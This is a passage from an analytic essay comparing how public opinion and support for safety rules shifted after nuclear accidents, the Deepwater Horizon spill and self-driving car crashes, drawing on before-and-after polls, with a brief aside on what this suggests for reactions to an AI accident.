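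Three Mile Island was big news abroad. In national polls that Resources collected, 97% of the French and 82% of the Japanese had heard of it, and 82% of West Germans said they had followed the reports closely. Polling figures from before and after the accident exist for five countries besides the United States. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France.

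About 76% of French people called the accident serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought France was immune from a similar one. But French opposition to nuclear power had been falling since 1977, and the accident did not stop the decline. Evidently, people can believe a similar accident could happen in their own country and still not turn against the technology.

The questions and the gaps between polls varied from country to country, so these results indicate at most the direction of change. The Swedish result is in some doubt, because *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) summarises a study by Jasper (1988) that found support surged in Sweden as well as in France. The two accounts could both be true if Swedish support fell at first and then recovered.

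### Chernobyl in Europe

Chernobyl moved European opinion much further, and it also spread radioactive fallout across the continent. Bauer has collected polls from 60 countries over 25 years, and he and his colleagues reduce each to an acceptance score:

acceptance = % in favour ÷ (% in favour + % opposed)

A country with 40% in favour and 40% opposed scores 0.5, whatever the number of undecided people. The median fall in the score from the year before an accident to the year after was 0.11 for Three Mile Island (11 countries), 0.33 for Chernobyl (17 countries) and 0.17 for Fukushima (32 countries).

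These figures are rough because the database holds one score per country and year, taken from the most favourable poll available, and combines questions about using nuclear power, building more plants and having one nearby. If the question changed between two years, the measured shift partly reflects the new wording. In the American polls, wording sometimes had a larger effect than an accident.

Within Europe, the size of the reaction depended partly on the fallout. In a review of before-and-after studies cited by Bauer and colleagues, Verplanken (1989) found larger changes where the dose was higher, and that opposition later fell back towards its long-term trend. Renn (1990) reached a similar conclusion about fallout. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports that he also found a larger and longer-lasting effect where more people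 had been indifferent to nuclear power beforehand. Verplanken also questioned the same Dutch people three times and found that supporters were more ambivalent than opponents and changed their minds more easily. The findings on indifference and ambivalence suggest that an accident mostly moves people whose views were weak to begin with.

### A slow collapse in Japan

Fukushima was a domestic disaster only for Japan, where more than 150,000 people were evacuated. Yet support for nuclear power there did not collapse at once. Between a 2007 poll and one that the newspaper Asahi Shimbun published in April 2011, about a month after the accident, the share who wanted to abolish nuclear power rose from 7% to 11%, and the share who wanted less of it rose from 21% to 30%. The share who wanted to keep the existing amount slipped from 53% to 51%, and the share who wanted more fell from 13% to 5%.

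*Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* (2012) treats this as little change. That somewhat understates the shift, since the two antinuclear answers together gained 13 points, but a majority still wanted at least as much nuclear power as before. Unease was more common than opposition, with 89% in the same poll saying the accident made them uneasy.

*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared face-to-face surveys of 959 Japanese adults in January 2007 and 1,399 in July 2011. The share who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% to 9%, and the share willing to support new plants if they were safer fell from 41% to 30%. Both were already low in 2007, probably because of a series of earlier accidents, including one at a uranium plant in Tokai-mura that killed two workers.

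The best before-and-after series covers only greater Tokyo. *Periodical Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, by Shinoda, Tsuchida and Kimura, reports the answers of 500 adults a year living within 30 kilometres of Tokyo Station. The survey used the same questions and quota sampling each time, and one round finished two months before the accident.

| Tokyo-area residents who… | January 2011 | January 2012 | January 2013 |
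|---|---|---|---|
| favour using nuclear power | 44% | 21% | 23% |
| favour giving it up | 14% | 49% | 50% |
| find it useful | 62% | 41% | 42% |
| feel anxious about it | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| are interested in the subject | 38% | 65% | 72% |

Net support for using nuclear power fell 58 points, from +30 to −28, more than twice the fall in America after Three Mile Island. A year later it was −27, so 98% of the drop remained. Yet throughout, more people called nuclear power useful than unnecessary. Many residents seem to have wanted to give up nuclear power even though they still thought the country benefited from it.

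Japanese opinion therefore probably kept moving for months after the accident. No single poll series has readings from both a month and a year afterwards, and the Asahi and Tokyo polls asked different questions. But in April a majority of the country still wanted to keep or expand nuclear power, and by January Tokyo residents who would give it up outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. In between, newspapers and weeklies became more critical, and dozens of books appeared about safety lapses and the temporary workers whom the industry had exposed to radiation. In American polls, support similarly fell a second time in 1979, when an official inquiry put Three Mile Island back on the front pages.

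Interest in the subject also grew by 7 points between the first and second years, slightly more than chance would explain. Downs would have expected people to be losing interest by then. The accident kept producing news because reactors were idle across the country and the government had to decide whether to restart them.

### Eleven years of opposition, then an energy shock

The Asahi Shimbun has asked every year since 2013 whether Japan's idle reactors should restart. Roughly 30% were in favour in the early polls. The February 2023 telephone poll of 1,181 people was the first to show a majority in favour, by 51% to 42%. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* links the change to the rise in energy costs after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

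| Poll | Date | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji Press | July 2022 | 48% | 28% |
| Asahi | February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| Asahi | February 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| Jiji Press | December 2025 | 45% | 26% |
| Asahi | February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

Japanese support for restarting nuclear plants rose quickly and then levelled off. In Asahi's polls it has stayed at about half since 2023, while opposition has fallen and more people are undecided. The latest figures come from Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) and Sputnik's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a wire report on the Asahi poll.

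Restarting an existing reactor is also a smaller step than building a new one. In August 2022, between the first two polls in the table, Asahi asked 998 voters about building new plants or expanding existing ones, and 58% were against and 34% in favour (Jeong, *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*).

Since 2014, the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), which promotes knowledge of nuclear power and works with the power companies, has asked 1,200 people each year what the country should do with nuclear power in the long run. JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査* (2025) reports that the share who want to keep it at its level before the Fukushima disaster or expand it was 10% in 2014, 11% in 2021, 17% in 2022 and 18% in 2024. Most of the rise came in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. If memories of the accident had simply been fading, the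 rise should have been gradual.

Meanwhile, the share who want to abolish nuclear power, either immediately or gradually, fell from 64% to 45%. Support rose by less than half of those 19 points. The share answering "don't know" rose from 21% to a record 33%. Nagata (2026), in *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, notes that this increase was largest among people aged 24 or under, the youngest of whom were babies in 2011. When JAERO asked the undecided why, a third said they did not know which information to believe.

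Whether Japanese support for nuclear power has recovered depends on what people are asked. Supporters of restarting reactors clearly outnumber opponents, but more than twice as many people would phase out nuclear power in the long term as would keep or expand it.

### Britain, Switzerland and China

Poortinga and colleagues found no sign that British opinion turned against nuclear power. They compared surveys of 1,491 people in 2005, 1,822 in early 2010 and 2,050 in August 2011, five months after the accident. About a third had a favourable impression of nuclear power each time. The share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits fell from 41% to 36% to 28%, and the share who wanted more plants rose from 9% to 17% to 23%.

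Some of that improvement may come from a change in method. The first two surveys were face to face and the third was online, and the share of respondents giving no opinion on these questions roughly doubled in the third. British support may also have dipped in the spring and recovered by August. Poortinga and colleagues refer to a "rebound", which implies an earlier fall. But a lasting effect as large as Japan's would still have shown up in the surveys.

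Switzerland's reaction was closer to Japan's, though the evidence on the initial shift is thin. In February 2011, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Berne approved a replacement for an existing nuclear plant. In the *Angstbarometer*, a yearly survey of about 700 Swiss residents, average worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 out of 10 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011, after eight years between 4.9 and 5.3.

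Kristiansen and colleagues then surveyed 657 people by telephone in March 2012, 1,013 in March 2013 and 1,000 in mid-2014. On a scale from 1 (in favour of nuclear energy) to 4 (against), the average was 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8. The last change is statistically significant but tiny. They had no survey of their own from before the accident, so they cannot say how far support had fallen, only that it had barely recovered after three years. Press coverage of nuclear energy's benefits had returned to about its old level in less than a year, but public opinion did not recover with it.

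*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports surveys of one area in China before the accident, soon after it, and three years later. By the third survey, acceptance, trust and perceived benefits had partly recovered. The groups whose acceptance had dropped most also recovered most. That may be a real pattern, or it may be chance, because a group whose second reading happened to be unusually low will tend to have a higher third one. People were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less tolerant of serious incidents. This last finding is useful for a study of safety rules because it shows people demanding a higher standard of safety even though they had become more accepting of the technology again.

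The widest before-and-after comparison was possible because the tsunami hit while the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which runs the same questionnaire in many countries, was partway through a round of interviews. Vogl's *Fukushima Effect on Environmental Attitudes* compares interviews conducted in 32 countries before and after 11 March 2011. On a scale from 0 to 100, the perceived danger of nuclear power stations averaged 67 before and 76 after. Concern about the environment in general was 49 before and 48 after, so the increase was not just a general rise in anxiety.

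Nobody had to remember an earlier opinion, which is a great advantage. But each country scheduled its own interviews, so some of the 9-point gap may reflect which countries happened to interview late. Among people interviewed after the accident, Vogl found no sign that the sense of danger declined as the weeks passed.

### Asking people what they used to think

Most of the dispute about causes rests on a single poll with a weaker design. Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries whether they favoured nuclear energy, and then what their view had been before the earthquake. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed 23,331 of these respondents in 41 countries. Of these, 51% said they had been in favour before the accident, and 46.5% were in favour after it.

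The poll asked people in a single interview what they thought before the accident and what they thought now. Differences between samples therefore cannot produce a false shift, and no other poll covers so many countries in the same weeks. But the poll measures how much people think they have changed. Latré and colleagues point out that, between the two opinion questions, the interviewer asked whether respondents had heard of the earthquake and the nuclear accident. That order could encourage people to report a change. Earlier research mostly found the opposite error, in which people assume they have always thought what they think now, but it concerned memories going back years.

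Bauer and colleagues say that people exaggerated how far their views had moved, but the averages suggest otherwise. From polls taken before and after the accident, they estimate that acceptance fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale after controlling for national characteristics. The median fall without controls was 17 points. When people were asked to recall their earlier views, the fall was 4.5 points. The two kinds of poll covered different countries, and the recall poll ended after a month while the others ran through 2011. The recalled figure could therefore be accurate if opinion kept falling afterwards, but it is hard to see it as exaggerated.

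The bias makes countries harder to compare because it probably varies between them. How people remember their earlier views probably depends on how much coverage of the accident they have seen. Some national results are also odd. Recalled support fell by 19 points in Iraq and rose by 20 in Morocco, which Latré and colleagues left out as an outlier. It's hard to think of anything about nuclear power that would explain both.

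### Distance, reactors and memory

Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) used the recall poll to ask which national characteristics predicted a large fall in support. They reported that support fell *more* in countries farther from Fukushima, perhaps because people there had less information. It also fell more where the press was less free and where nuclear power supplied a smaller share of electricity.

Latré and colleagues reanalysed the same poll with logistic regression, the method Soni used, in a version that takes account of the fact that respondents are grouped within countries. In simplified form it is

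ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*Z* + *b*₃(*F* × *Z*)

where *p* is again the probability of support, *F* is 0 for the recalled view and 1 for the present one, and *Z* is a characteristic of the country, such as its distance from the accident. The coefficient *b*₂ covers differences in support that existed before the accident. The important one is *b*₃, which measures whether the accident's effect was larger or smaller where *Z* was higher.

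Support fell less in countries farther from the accident (*b*₃ for distance was positive), the reverse of what Kim, Kim and Kim had found in the same data. This result was no longer significant without China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Support fell more in countries that were building reactors at the time, but not when Latré and colleagues excluded China and Russia. Press freedom and the share of electricity from nuclear power made no detectable difference. Latré and colleagues conclude that national characteristics explain a good deal about how popular nuclear power is, but little about how much an accident changes its popularity.

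Bauer and colleagues replaced the recalled opinions with their historical polls for 28 countries, 20 of which Kim, Kim and Kim had also studied. Distance from the accident was not significant. Bauer and colleagues write that its tendency was the same as in the original study, but they count falls in support as negative numbers, so their positive coefficient means that support fell less farther away, which agrees with Latré. Support also fell less in countries with reactors and, contrary to the original study, in countries with a less free press. Bauer and colleagues say that the model explains very little, but it accounted for about 43% of the variation between countries even after adjusting for the number of predictors.

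They propose a "challenge and response" model, in which a distant accident is the challenge and a country's memory of its past debates about nuclear power shapes the response. The strongest evidence is that countries with a large fall in acceptance after Chernobyl also had a large one after Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. Only 11 countries have the necessary polls, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. Italy, which had the largest falls both times, contributes a lot to the correlation, but a weaker pattern remains without it. Acceptance in Denmark, France, Germany and the United States fell by an average of 32 points after Chernobyl and 22 after Fukushima. In Belgium, Finland and Ireland, which belong to a group that averaged a 15-point fall after Chernobyl, it fell by 7 to 9 points after Fukushima.

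This correlation could have a cause other than memory. Whatever made Italians react strongly in 1986, such as a strong antinuclear movement or a distrusted government, may still have been present in 2011. But reactions to Three Mile Island did not predict reactions to Chernobyl (a correlation of 0.08, again in 11 countries), which is weak evidence against the idea that some nations are more easily alarmed.

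The evidence for the rest of the model is weaker. Bauer and colleagues also expected the trend in acceptance between 1996 and 2010 to matter. Across all the countries with data, rising acceptance was associated with a slightly smaller fall after Fukushima, but in their main sample of 23 countries it was associated with a much larger one. They interpret the second result as a sign of disappointed hopes. Yet Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, the group of countries with the worst falls, had no such upward trend.

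### Why some shifts were large and lasting

National statistics may predict so little because they leave out what people thought the accident meant for them. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that many Britons thought the causes of the Fukushima accident were unlikely to occur in Britain, which does not have Japan's earthquakes and tsunamis. Eiser and colleagues (1989) found that people's attitudes after Chernobyl were closely related to whether they blamed that reactor and its operators or nuclear technology in general. Bauer and colleagues describe a long-standing belief in Finland that Finnish reactors were different. People in China and South Korea, where recalled support fell by 14 and 12 points, had less reason to think their own country was different, since Latré and colleagues note that countries in the region often face similar earthquake or tsunami risks.

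An AI company's customers in different countries often use the same model. If the model itself failed, people in one of those countries would find it harder to argue that their system is different from the one that failed. National reactions to an AI accident may therefore differ less than reactions to nuclear accidents did, unless the public blames the failure on how one particular customer used the system.

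An accident at home does not always change public opinion for long. In July 2007 an earthquake struck Niigata, and radioactive water leaked from the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. In Shinoda and colleagues' Tokyo surveys, 43% favoured using nuclear power two months before the earthquake and 42% seventeen months after it, and slightly fewer people were anxious in the later survey. Any reaction had faded by then. Fukushima was far worse, and official and private investigators concluded that the operator and the regulators could have prevented it. Japan's loss of trust was therefore partly a response to accurate information, and a reassurance campaign like the American industry's in 1986 was unlikely to reverse it quickly.

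By 2024 trust had partly returned. In JAERO's survey, the share who associated nuclear power with the words "cannot be trusted" had fallen to 13%, about the same as before the accident. But that decline was gradual, while support for using nuclear power jumped in 2022. Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026) attributes the growing calls for nuclear power to soaring electricity bills, which the shutdown of the reactors had helped to raise. In early 2026 a reactor restarted at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant owned by TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima. It was the 15th reactor to restart since the disaster, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

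## Opinion after accidents with oil, aircraft, self-driving cars and social media

Nuclear power may be a special case, because people associate it with bombs and invisible radiation. Offshore drilling and self-driving cars provide a check, because American pollsters asked about each shortly before a famous accident and repeated their questions soon afterwards.

The comparison leaves out the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. It has no verified poll results on the same question from just before and just after any of these events.

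### Drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, explosions on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later. According to Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014), over 200 million gallons of oil flowed into the Gulf, the largest accidental marine spill in history.

Pew has the best series on drilling. Ten weeks before the explosion, it asked whether the government should allow more drilling in American waters, and it repeated the question with the same wording over the next two years. Pew Research Center's *March 2012 Political Survey* (2012) lists the answers alongside those on other energy policies. The figures are the percentages in favour.

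| Pew poll | More offshore drilling | More nuclear power | Funding for wind, solar and hydrogen research | More public transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 70 |
| May 2010 | 54 | 45 | 73 | 65 |
| June 2010 | 44 | 47 | 75 | 64 |
| October 2010 | 51 | 45 | 74 | 63 |
| March 2011 | 57 | 39 | 74 | 61 |
| November 2011 | 58 | 39 | 68 | – |
| March 2012 | 65 | 44 | 69 | 65 |

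Support for drilling fell by 19 points between February and June. Opposition rose from 31% to 52%, so net support fell by 40 points, much more than the 25-point drop Harris recorded after Three Mile Island. Support was lowest two months after the explosion, while oil was still escaping.

Other polls showed the same decline. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Increased Coastal Oil Drilling* (2010) compares three polls of registered voters, in which support for more coastal drilling fell from 70% in early April to 60% in early May and 52% in late May. The first two were Fox News polls, so Gallup had no figure of its own from before the spill. The polls confirm that support fell, but the exact size of the drop is reliable only if both firms sampled voters in the same way.

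The other columns of Pew's table show that the spill did not cause all of the early fall in support for drilling. Between February and May, support also fell by 7 points for nuclear power and by 5 points each for public transport and clean energy research. An oil spill might make people warier of reactors, but it is hard to see why it would put them off buses or solar panels. Perhaps the February sample was unusually keen on all kinds of energy policy, or people had become more sceptical of government action in general. Support for drilling had fallen by 9 points by May, only about 3 points more than the average for the other three policies, and that difference could easily be chance. By June the gap was 14 points, which is much too large to be chance.

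### How support for drilling came back

A year after the explosion, most of the lost support had returned. In Pew's polling, support was back to 57% by March 2011, with 6 of the 19 lost points (32%) still to recover. YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011) puts support at 62% before the spill, 44% at the low and 57% in April 2011, so 28% of the drop remained. In Pew's series, support passed its February 2010 level at some point between November 2011 and March 2012, so full recovery took roughly 19 to 23 months. Support had been slightly higher in April 2009, at 68%, and 3 of the 24 points lost since that poll were still missing in March 2012.

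Energy prices probably helped, as they did with nuclear power. Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011) reports that 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy in March 2011, up from 38% a year earlier. Support for drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge was 49%, up from 43% in 2008 and the highest Gallup had recorded. The refuge had had no spill for people to forget, so some of the renewed support must have come from a greater wish for oil. Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Oil and Gas Production Grows* (2012) reports that the share who put producing more oil, coal and gas ahead of developing alternatives also rose, from 29% in 2011 to 39% in 2012.

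Memories of the spill were fading during the same months, so the polls can't separate that effect from the effect of prices. One poll, taken days after the Fukushima accident began, found support for nuclear power tied for its lowest level, while support for drilling continued to recover (Pew Research Center, 2011). People did not treat bad news about one energy source as a reason to oppose the other, at least when petrol was expensive.

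### Blaming BP without giving up on oil

In the May poll, 63% of respondents rated BP's response to the leak as only fair or poor, and 54% said the same of the federal government's (Pew Research Center, *Support for Offshore Drilling Declines*, 2010). Eilperin and Cohen (2010), reporting on a June Washington Post-ABC News poll, wrote that Americans also blamed regulators.

At the end of May, with oil coming ashore, only 19% of Gallup's respondents opposed all drilling in coastal waters. Later, when the well seemed to be capped, Gallup's *Americans Divided About Future Gulf Drilling* found the public evenly split on whether to keep the government's temporary ban on most offshore drilling in the Gulf. It also found that 49% thought BP should be allowed to drill again in the same area, while 46% thought it should not.

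This ban is the closest thing in these polls to a safety rule, since the government imposed it to allow time for new safety measures. It also threatened jobs. Using a panel that answered twelve surveys between 2008 and 2010, *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion* argues that an accident like this one can make people in places that depend on the industry respond according to their economic interests. A national average combines their answers with those of people who had nothing to lose from the ban.

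By April 2011, more than half the public still rated BP's clean-up fair or poor. But 64% told YouGov that the spill was an unusual accident rather than something to expect often, and 57% wanted more drilling. These views are compatible, because someone who thinks BP was careless can conclude that BP should pay and other companies should keep drilling.

Americans had also become less likely to see oil spills as unavoidable. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, 74% told CBS and the *New York Times* that such spills were unavoidable if the country was to have enough energy. In May 2010, 41% agreed and 45% did not. The polls were 21 years apart, so they can't show that Deepwater Horizon caused the change. But a person who thinks spills are avoidable has good reason to want both drilling and stricter rules for it, so the return of support for drilling doesn't show that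 support for regulating it had disappeared.

Some of the questions asked that spring were poor measures of change. Public Policy Polling's *Offshore Drilling* (2010) asked voters how the spill had affected their views, and 21% said it had made them *more* likely to support drilling. Many were presumably stating the view they already held, as with Quinnipiac's question about Fukushima. The Post-ABC poll shows the effect of offering a middle option. Asked about the number of offshore wells, 31% wanted fewer and 41% wanted the same number, so at most 28% wanted more. A week later, Pew asked only whether people favoured or opposed more drilling, and 44% were in favour.

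### Self-driving cars and the death in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was probably the first pedestrian killed by such a car. AAA, the American motoring organisation, had asked drivers the previous December whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and it asked again in the first week of April.

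AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that the share of people afraid of self-driving cars rose from 63% to 73%. Among millennials, who had been the keenest group, it rose from 49% to 64%. The poll of 1,014 adults ran from 5 to 8 April, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *National survey shows increasing fear of driverless vehicles*, less than three weeks after the death. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reports a similar shift in a larger sample. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% in January to 50% around the start of April.

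Someone also died that month in a Tesla running its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, according to Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018). Both polls therefore measure the combined effect of the Uber and Tesla accidents.

It is harder to say how long the shift lasted. These are AAA's survey results from before and after the events of 2018, and from around the next famous accident.

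| AAA poll | Too afraid to ride | Change from the row above | Famous accident in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | −15 | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | +10 | Uber and Tesla deaths |
| Early 2019 | 71% | −2 | – |
| 2022 | 55% | −16 | – |
| Early 2023 | 68% | +13 | – |
| Early 2024 | 66% | −2 | Cruise injury |
| January 2025 | 61% | −5 | – |

*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, an article on Cars.com, reports that 71% were afraid, which implies that 80% of the increase remained after most of a year. But the increase is measured from AAA's December figure of 63%, which was unusually low. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) notes that 78% had been afraid in early 2017. If the December figure was low partly by chance, some of the apparently lasting effect of the deaths would be a return to normal.

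Reuters and Ipsos had a better baseline, a January 2018 poll of 2,592 adults in which 27% were comfortable with riding in a self-driving car and about two thirds were not. Insurance Journal's *Americans Still Don’t Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the next year's results as similar. Morning Consult had recorded a 14-point jump in distrust. Chance could account for only about 3 of those points, so the jump was real, but most of it had probably disappeared within a year.

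Brookings (2018) made a false before-and-after comparison. It found that 21% of internet users were inclined to ride in a self-driving car and presented this as a small drop from earlier surveys, including the Reuters poll and a postal survey in which 25% said they were likely to ride in one. But the surveys differed in their questions, their samples and how they reached people.

### The Cruise injury and the years since

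On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the accident.

Public fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the injury. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reports that 66% of respondents were afraid in the first AAA poll afterwards, down from 68% a year before. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) puts the figure at 61% by January 2025. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026) reports that the market research firm J.D. Power's index of confidence in automated vehicles rose 2 points from 2023 to 2024 and has since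 stayed at 39 out of 100.

Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* covers a larger, earlier jump, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before Cruise drew much attention outside the industry. That rise and the 15-point fall during 2017 were both bigger than the rise after the Uber and Tesla deaths, and neither followed a comparably famous accident. The share of drivers who were unsure about self-driving vehicles rose from 7% in 2018 to 25% in 2024. Drivers may have become far less certain, or AAA may have changed the answers it offered, which would make comparisons across those years doubtful.

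The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is a steadier source and gives a different picture of the trend. It is based on the same questions, asked each summer of about 2,000 people from a randomly recruited panel. Drivers watch a video explaining the levels of automation, and the survey includes only those who report some understanding of them. Trust in fully automated cars and comfort with riding in a robotaxi both declined over the period. Trust in driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed while a human stays in charge, increased.

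Tesla's Autopilot belongs to that second category, so drivers came to trust the kind of system involved in one of the 2018 deaths while growing warier of the kind involved in the other. They seem to distinguish between machines that help them and machines that replace them, regardless of the accident record. The Foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes may have shaped these views. If so, minor incidents could have affected opinion more than the famous ones. But the survey results cannot show the effect of any single accident, because the survey began after the Uber death and the published tests were for a trend across all seven years, not for a break after October 2023.

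The most recent polls show opinion moving in different directions because they measure different things. James reports in Gallup's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that the share who think roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% in 2018 to 58% in October 2025, while the share who would own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19%. Enthusiasm rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in May 2026 in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable riding* (2026) found that 71% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. No single event explains this pattern. Only one adult in ten told Gallup they had ever been in a driverless car.

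### The accidents side by side

The table includes the nuclear accidents alongside the newer cases. It uses net support where possible, but the car polls give figures for only one answer, so their changes look smaller than they would as net support. "Remaining" is persistence, measured with the available poll closest to one year after the accident.

| Accident and public | Before and worst reading | Remaining | Deaths | Blame |
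|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, US (Harris) | Net +26 to +1 | 56% after 10 months | 0 | The plant's owner; many also expected worse accidents |
| Chernobyl, 17 countries | Acceptance down 33 points out of 100 (median) | Not comparable | About 30 at first; later cancer deaths disputed | The operators or nuclear power itself, depending on the person |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa leak, Tokyo | Support 43% to 42% after 17 months | No shift left to measure | 0 from the leak | Not measured |
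| Fukushima, Tokyo | Net +30 to −28 | 98% after 22 months | None from acute radiation | The operator and regulators |
| Fukushima, US (Pew) | Net +1 to −14 | 40% after 12 months | As above | Not measured |
| Deepwater Horizon, US (Pew) | Net +32 to −8 | 30% after 11 months | 11 | BP, then the government |
| Uber and Tesla, US (AAA) | Fear 63% to 73% | 80% in AAA's polls, near 0 in Reuters/Ipsos | 2 | Not measured |
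| Cruise, US (AAA) | Fear 68% to 66% | No shift | 0 | Not measured |

The number of deaths in an accident predicts very little about how far opinion will move. Three Mile Island killed nobody and moved opinion further than two deaths on the road did. This fits Slovic's theory, since a reactor out of control suggests worse to come. The theory fits the Cruise accident less well, because that accident also looked like a machine failing to understand what it was doing, yet the polls didn't move. Perhaps the most easily alarmed people had already turned against self-driving cars, but 68% were already afraid, which still left plenty of room for fear to rise.

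How long the accident stays in the news seems to matter more. Oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months, and Japan argued about its idle reactors for years after Fukushima. The largest shifts in the table followed these two accidents, and both times opinion was worse months later than in the first weeks. People have less time to change their minds after a single crash. However, there are only a handful of cases, and two of them are the same accident seen from different countries. Severe accidents also tend to last longer, so severity may explain part of the pattern.

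Among the large shifts in opinion, those where people blamed a company and called the accident unusual faded most. In Tokyo, where distrust extended to the regulators and the whole system of supervision, opinion had barely recovered after two years. The comparison is suggestive, but Americans also faced rising petrol prices, and Japan's disaster happened at home. The evidence here that people can distrust a firm for years while still accepting its technology comes mainly from BP. Polls on both Boeing and flying, or on both Facebook and social media in general, would test this better.

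Support for safety rules depends partly on whether an accident damages trust in one company or in the technology itself. People who have lost faith in one company may be satisfied by a fine, a new chief executive or a suspended permit, none of which binds its competitors. People who reject the technology may want it stopped, as half of Tokyo did. Support for general rules is most likely among people who want to keep the technology but don't trust any company to run it unsupervised. Most Americans held this view after Three Mile Island. The drilling and car polls rarely covered it, since they measured whether people wanted more of the technology or would use it.

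### The accidents nobody polled

The table covers only accidents important enough for a pollster or researcher to look for their effect, and most accidents are not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, while the car polls above deal with three accidents. Even the database leaves out many minor events, because it relies on press reports.

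Polling more often after alarming accidents than after others inflates the apparent effect of accidents on opinion. Suppose 20 accidents happen, of which 4 raise fear by 10 points and 16 have no effect. The average effect is 2 points. If pollsters study all 4 alarming accidents and a quarter of the others, the average across those 8 cases is 5 points, more than double the true average. The bias is worse if newspapers report only the polls that found a change, because few people read stories about unchanged opinion.

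The timing of polls adds to the problem. AAA usually runs its surveys around the turn of the year, and it added the April 2018 poll soon after the deaths. Such polls are useful, but they leave the record with more data from the weeks of greatest alarm than from the quieter months that follow.

Surveys that run on a fixed schedule avoid part of this bias because they also cover accidents that did not change opinion. The Cruise and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa rows both come from such surveys, and neither shows a lasting shift. If nothing else is known about an AI accident, these two cases are probably a better guide than Deepwater Horizon. The cases with larger shifts become the relevant comparison once an accident has been front-page news for weeks.

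## Whether accidents divide the public by party

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, so their disagreement afterwards does not prove that the accident divided them. To judge that, we need to know how much the partisan gap changed. A gap can grow because the two parties move in opposite directions, or because both become warier of the technology but one moves further. A majority for stricter rules is much easier to assemble in the second case.

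### Drilling before and after the Gulf spill

Pew Research Center's *Growing Opposition to Increased Offshore Drilling* (2010) breaks down the fall in support by party. The table shows the percentages in favour of more offshore drilling, adding figures from Pew's report of the previous month and from its *Support for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling Rebounds* (2011) and *Those Aware of Fracking Favor Its Use* (2012).

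| Pew poll | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 88 | 67 | 56 | 32 |
| February 2010 | 74 | 66 | 54 | 20 |
| May 2010 | 76 | 53 | 41 | 35 |
| June 2010 | 63 | 45 | 27 | 36 |
| March 2011 | 81 | 54 | 46 | 35 |
| March 2012 | 89 | 64 | 50 | 39 |

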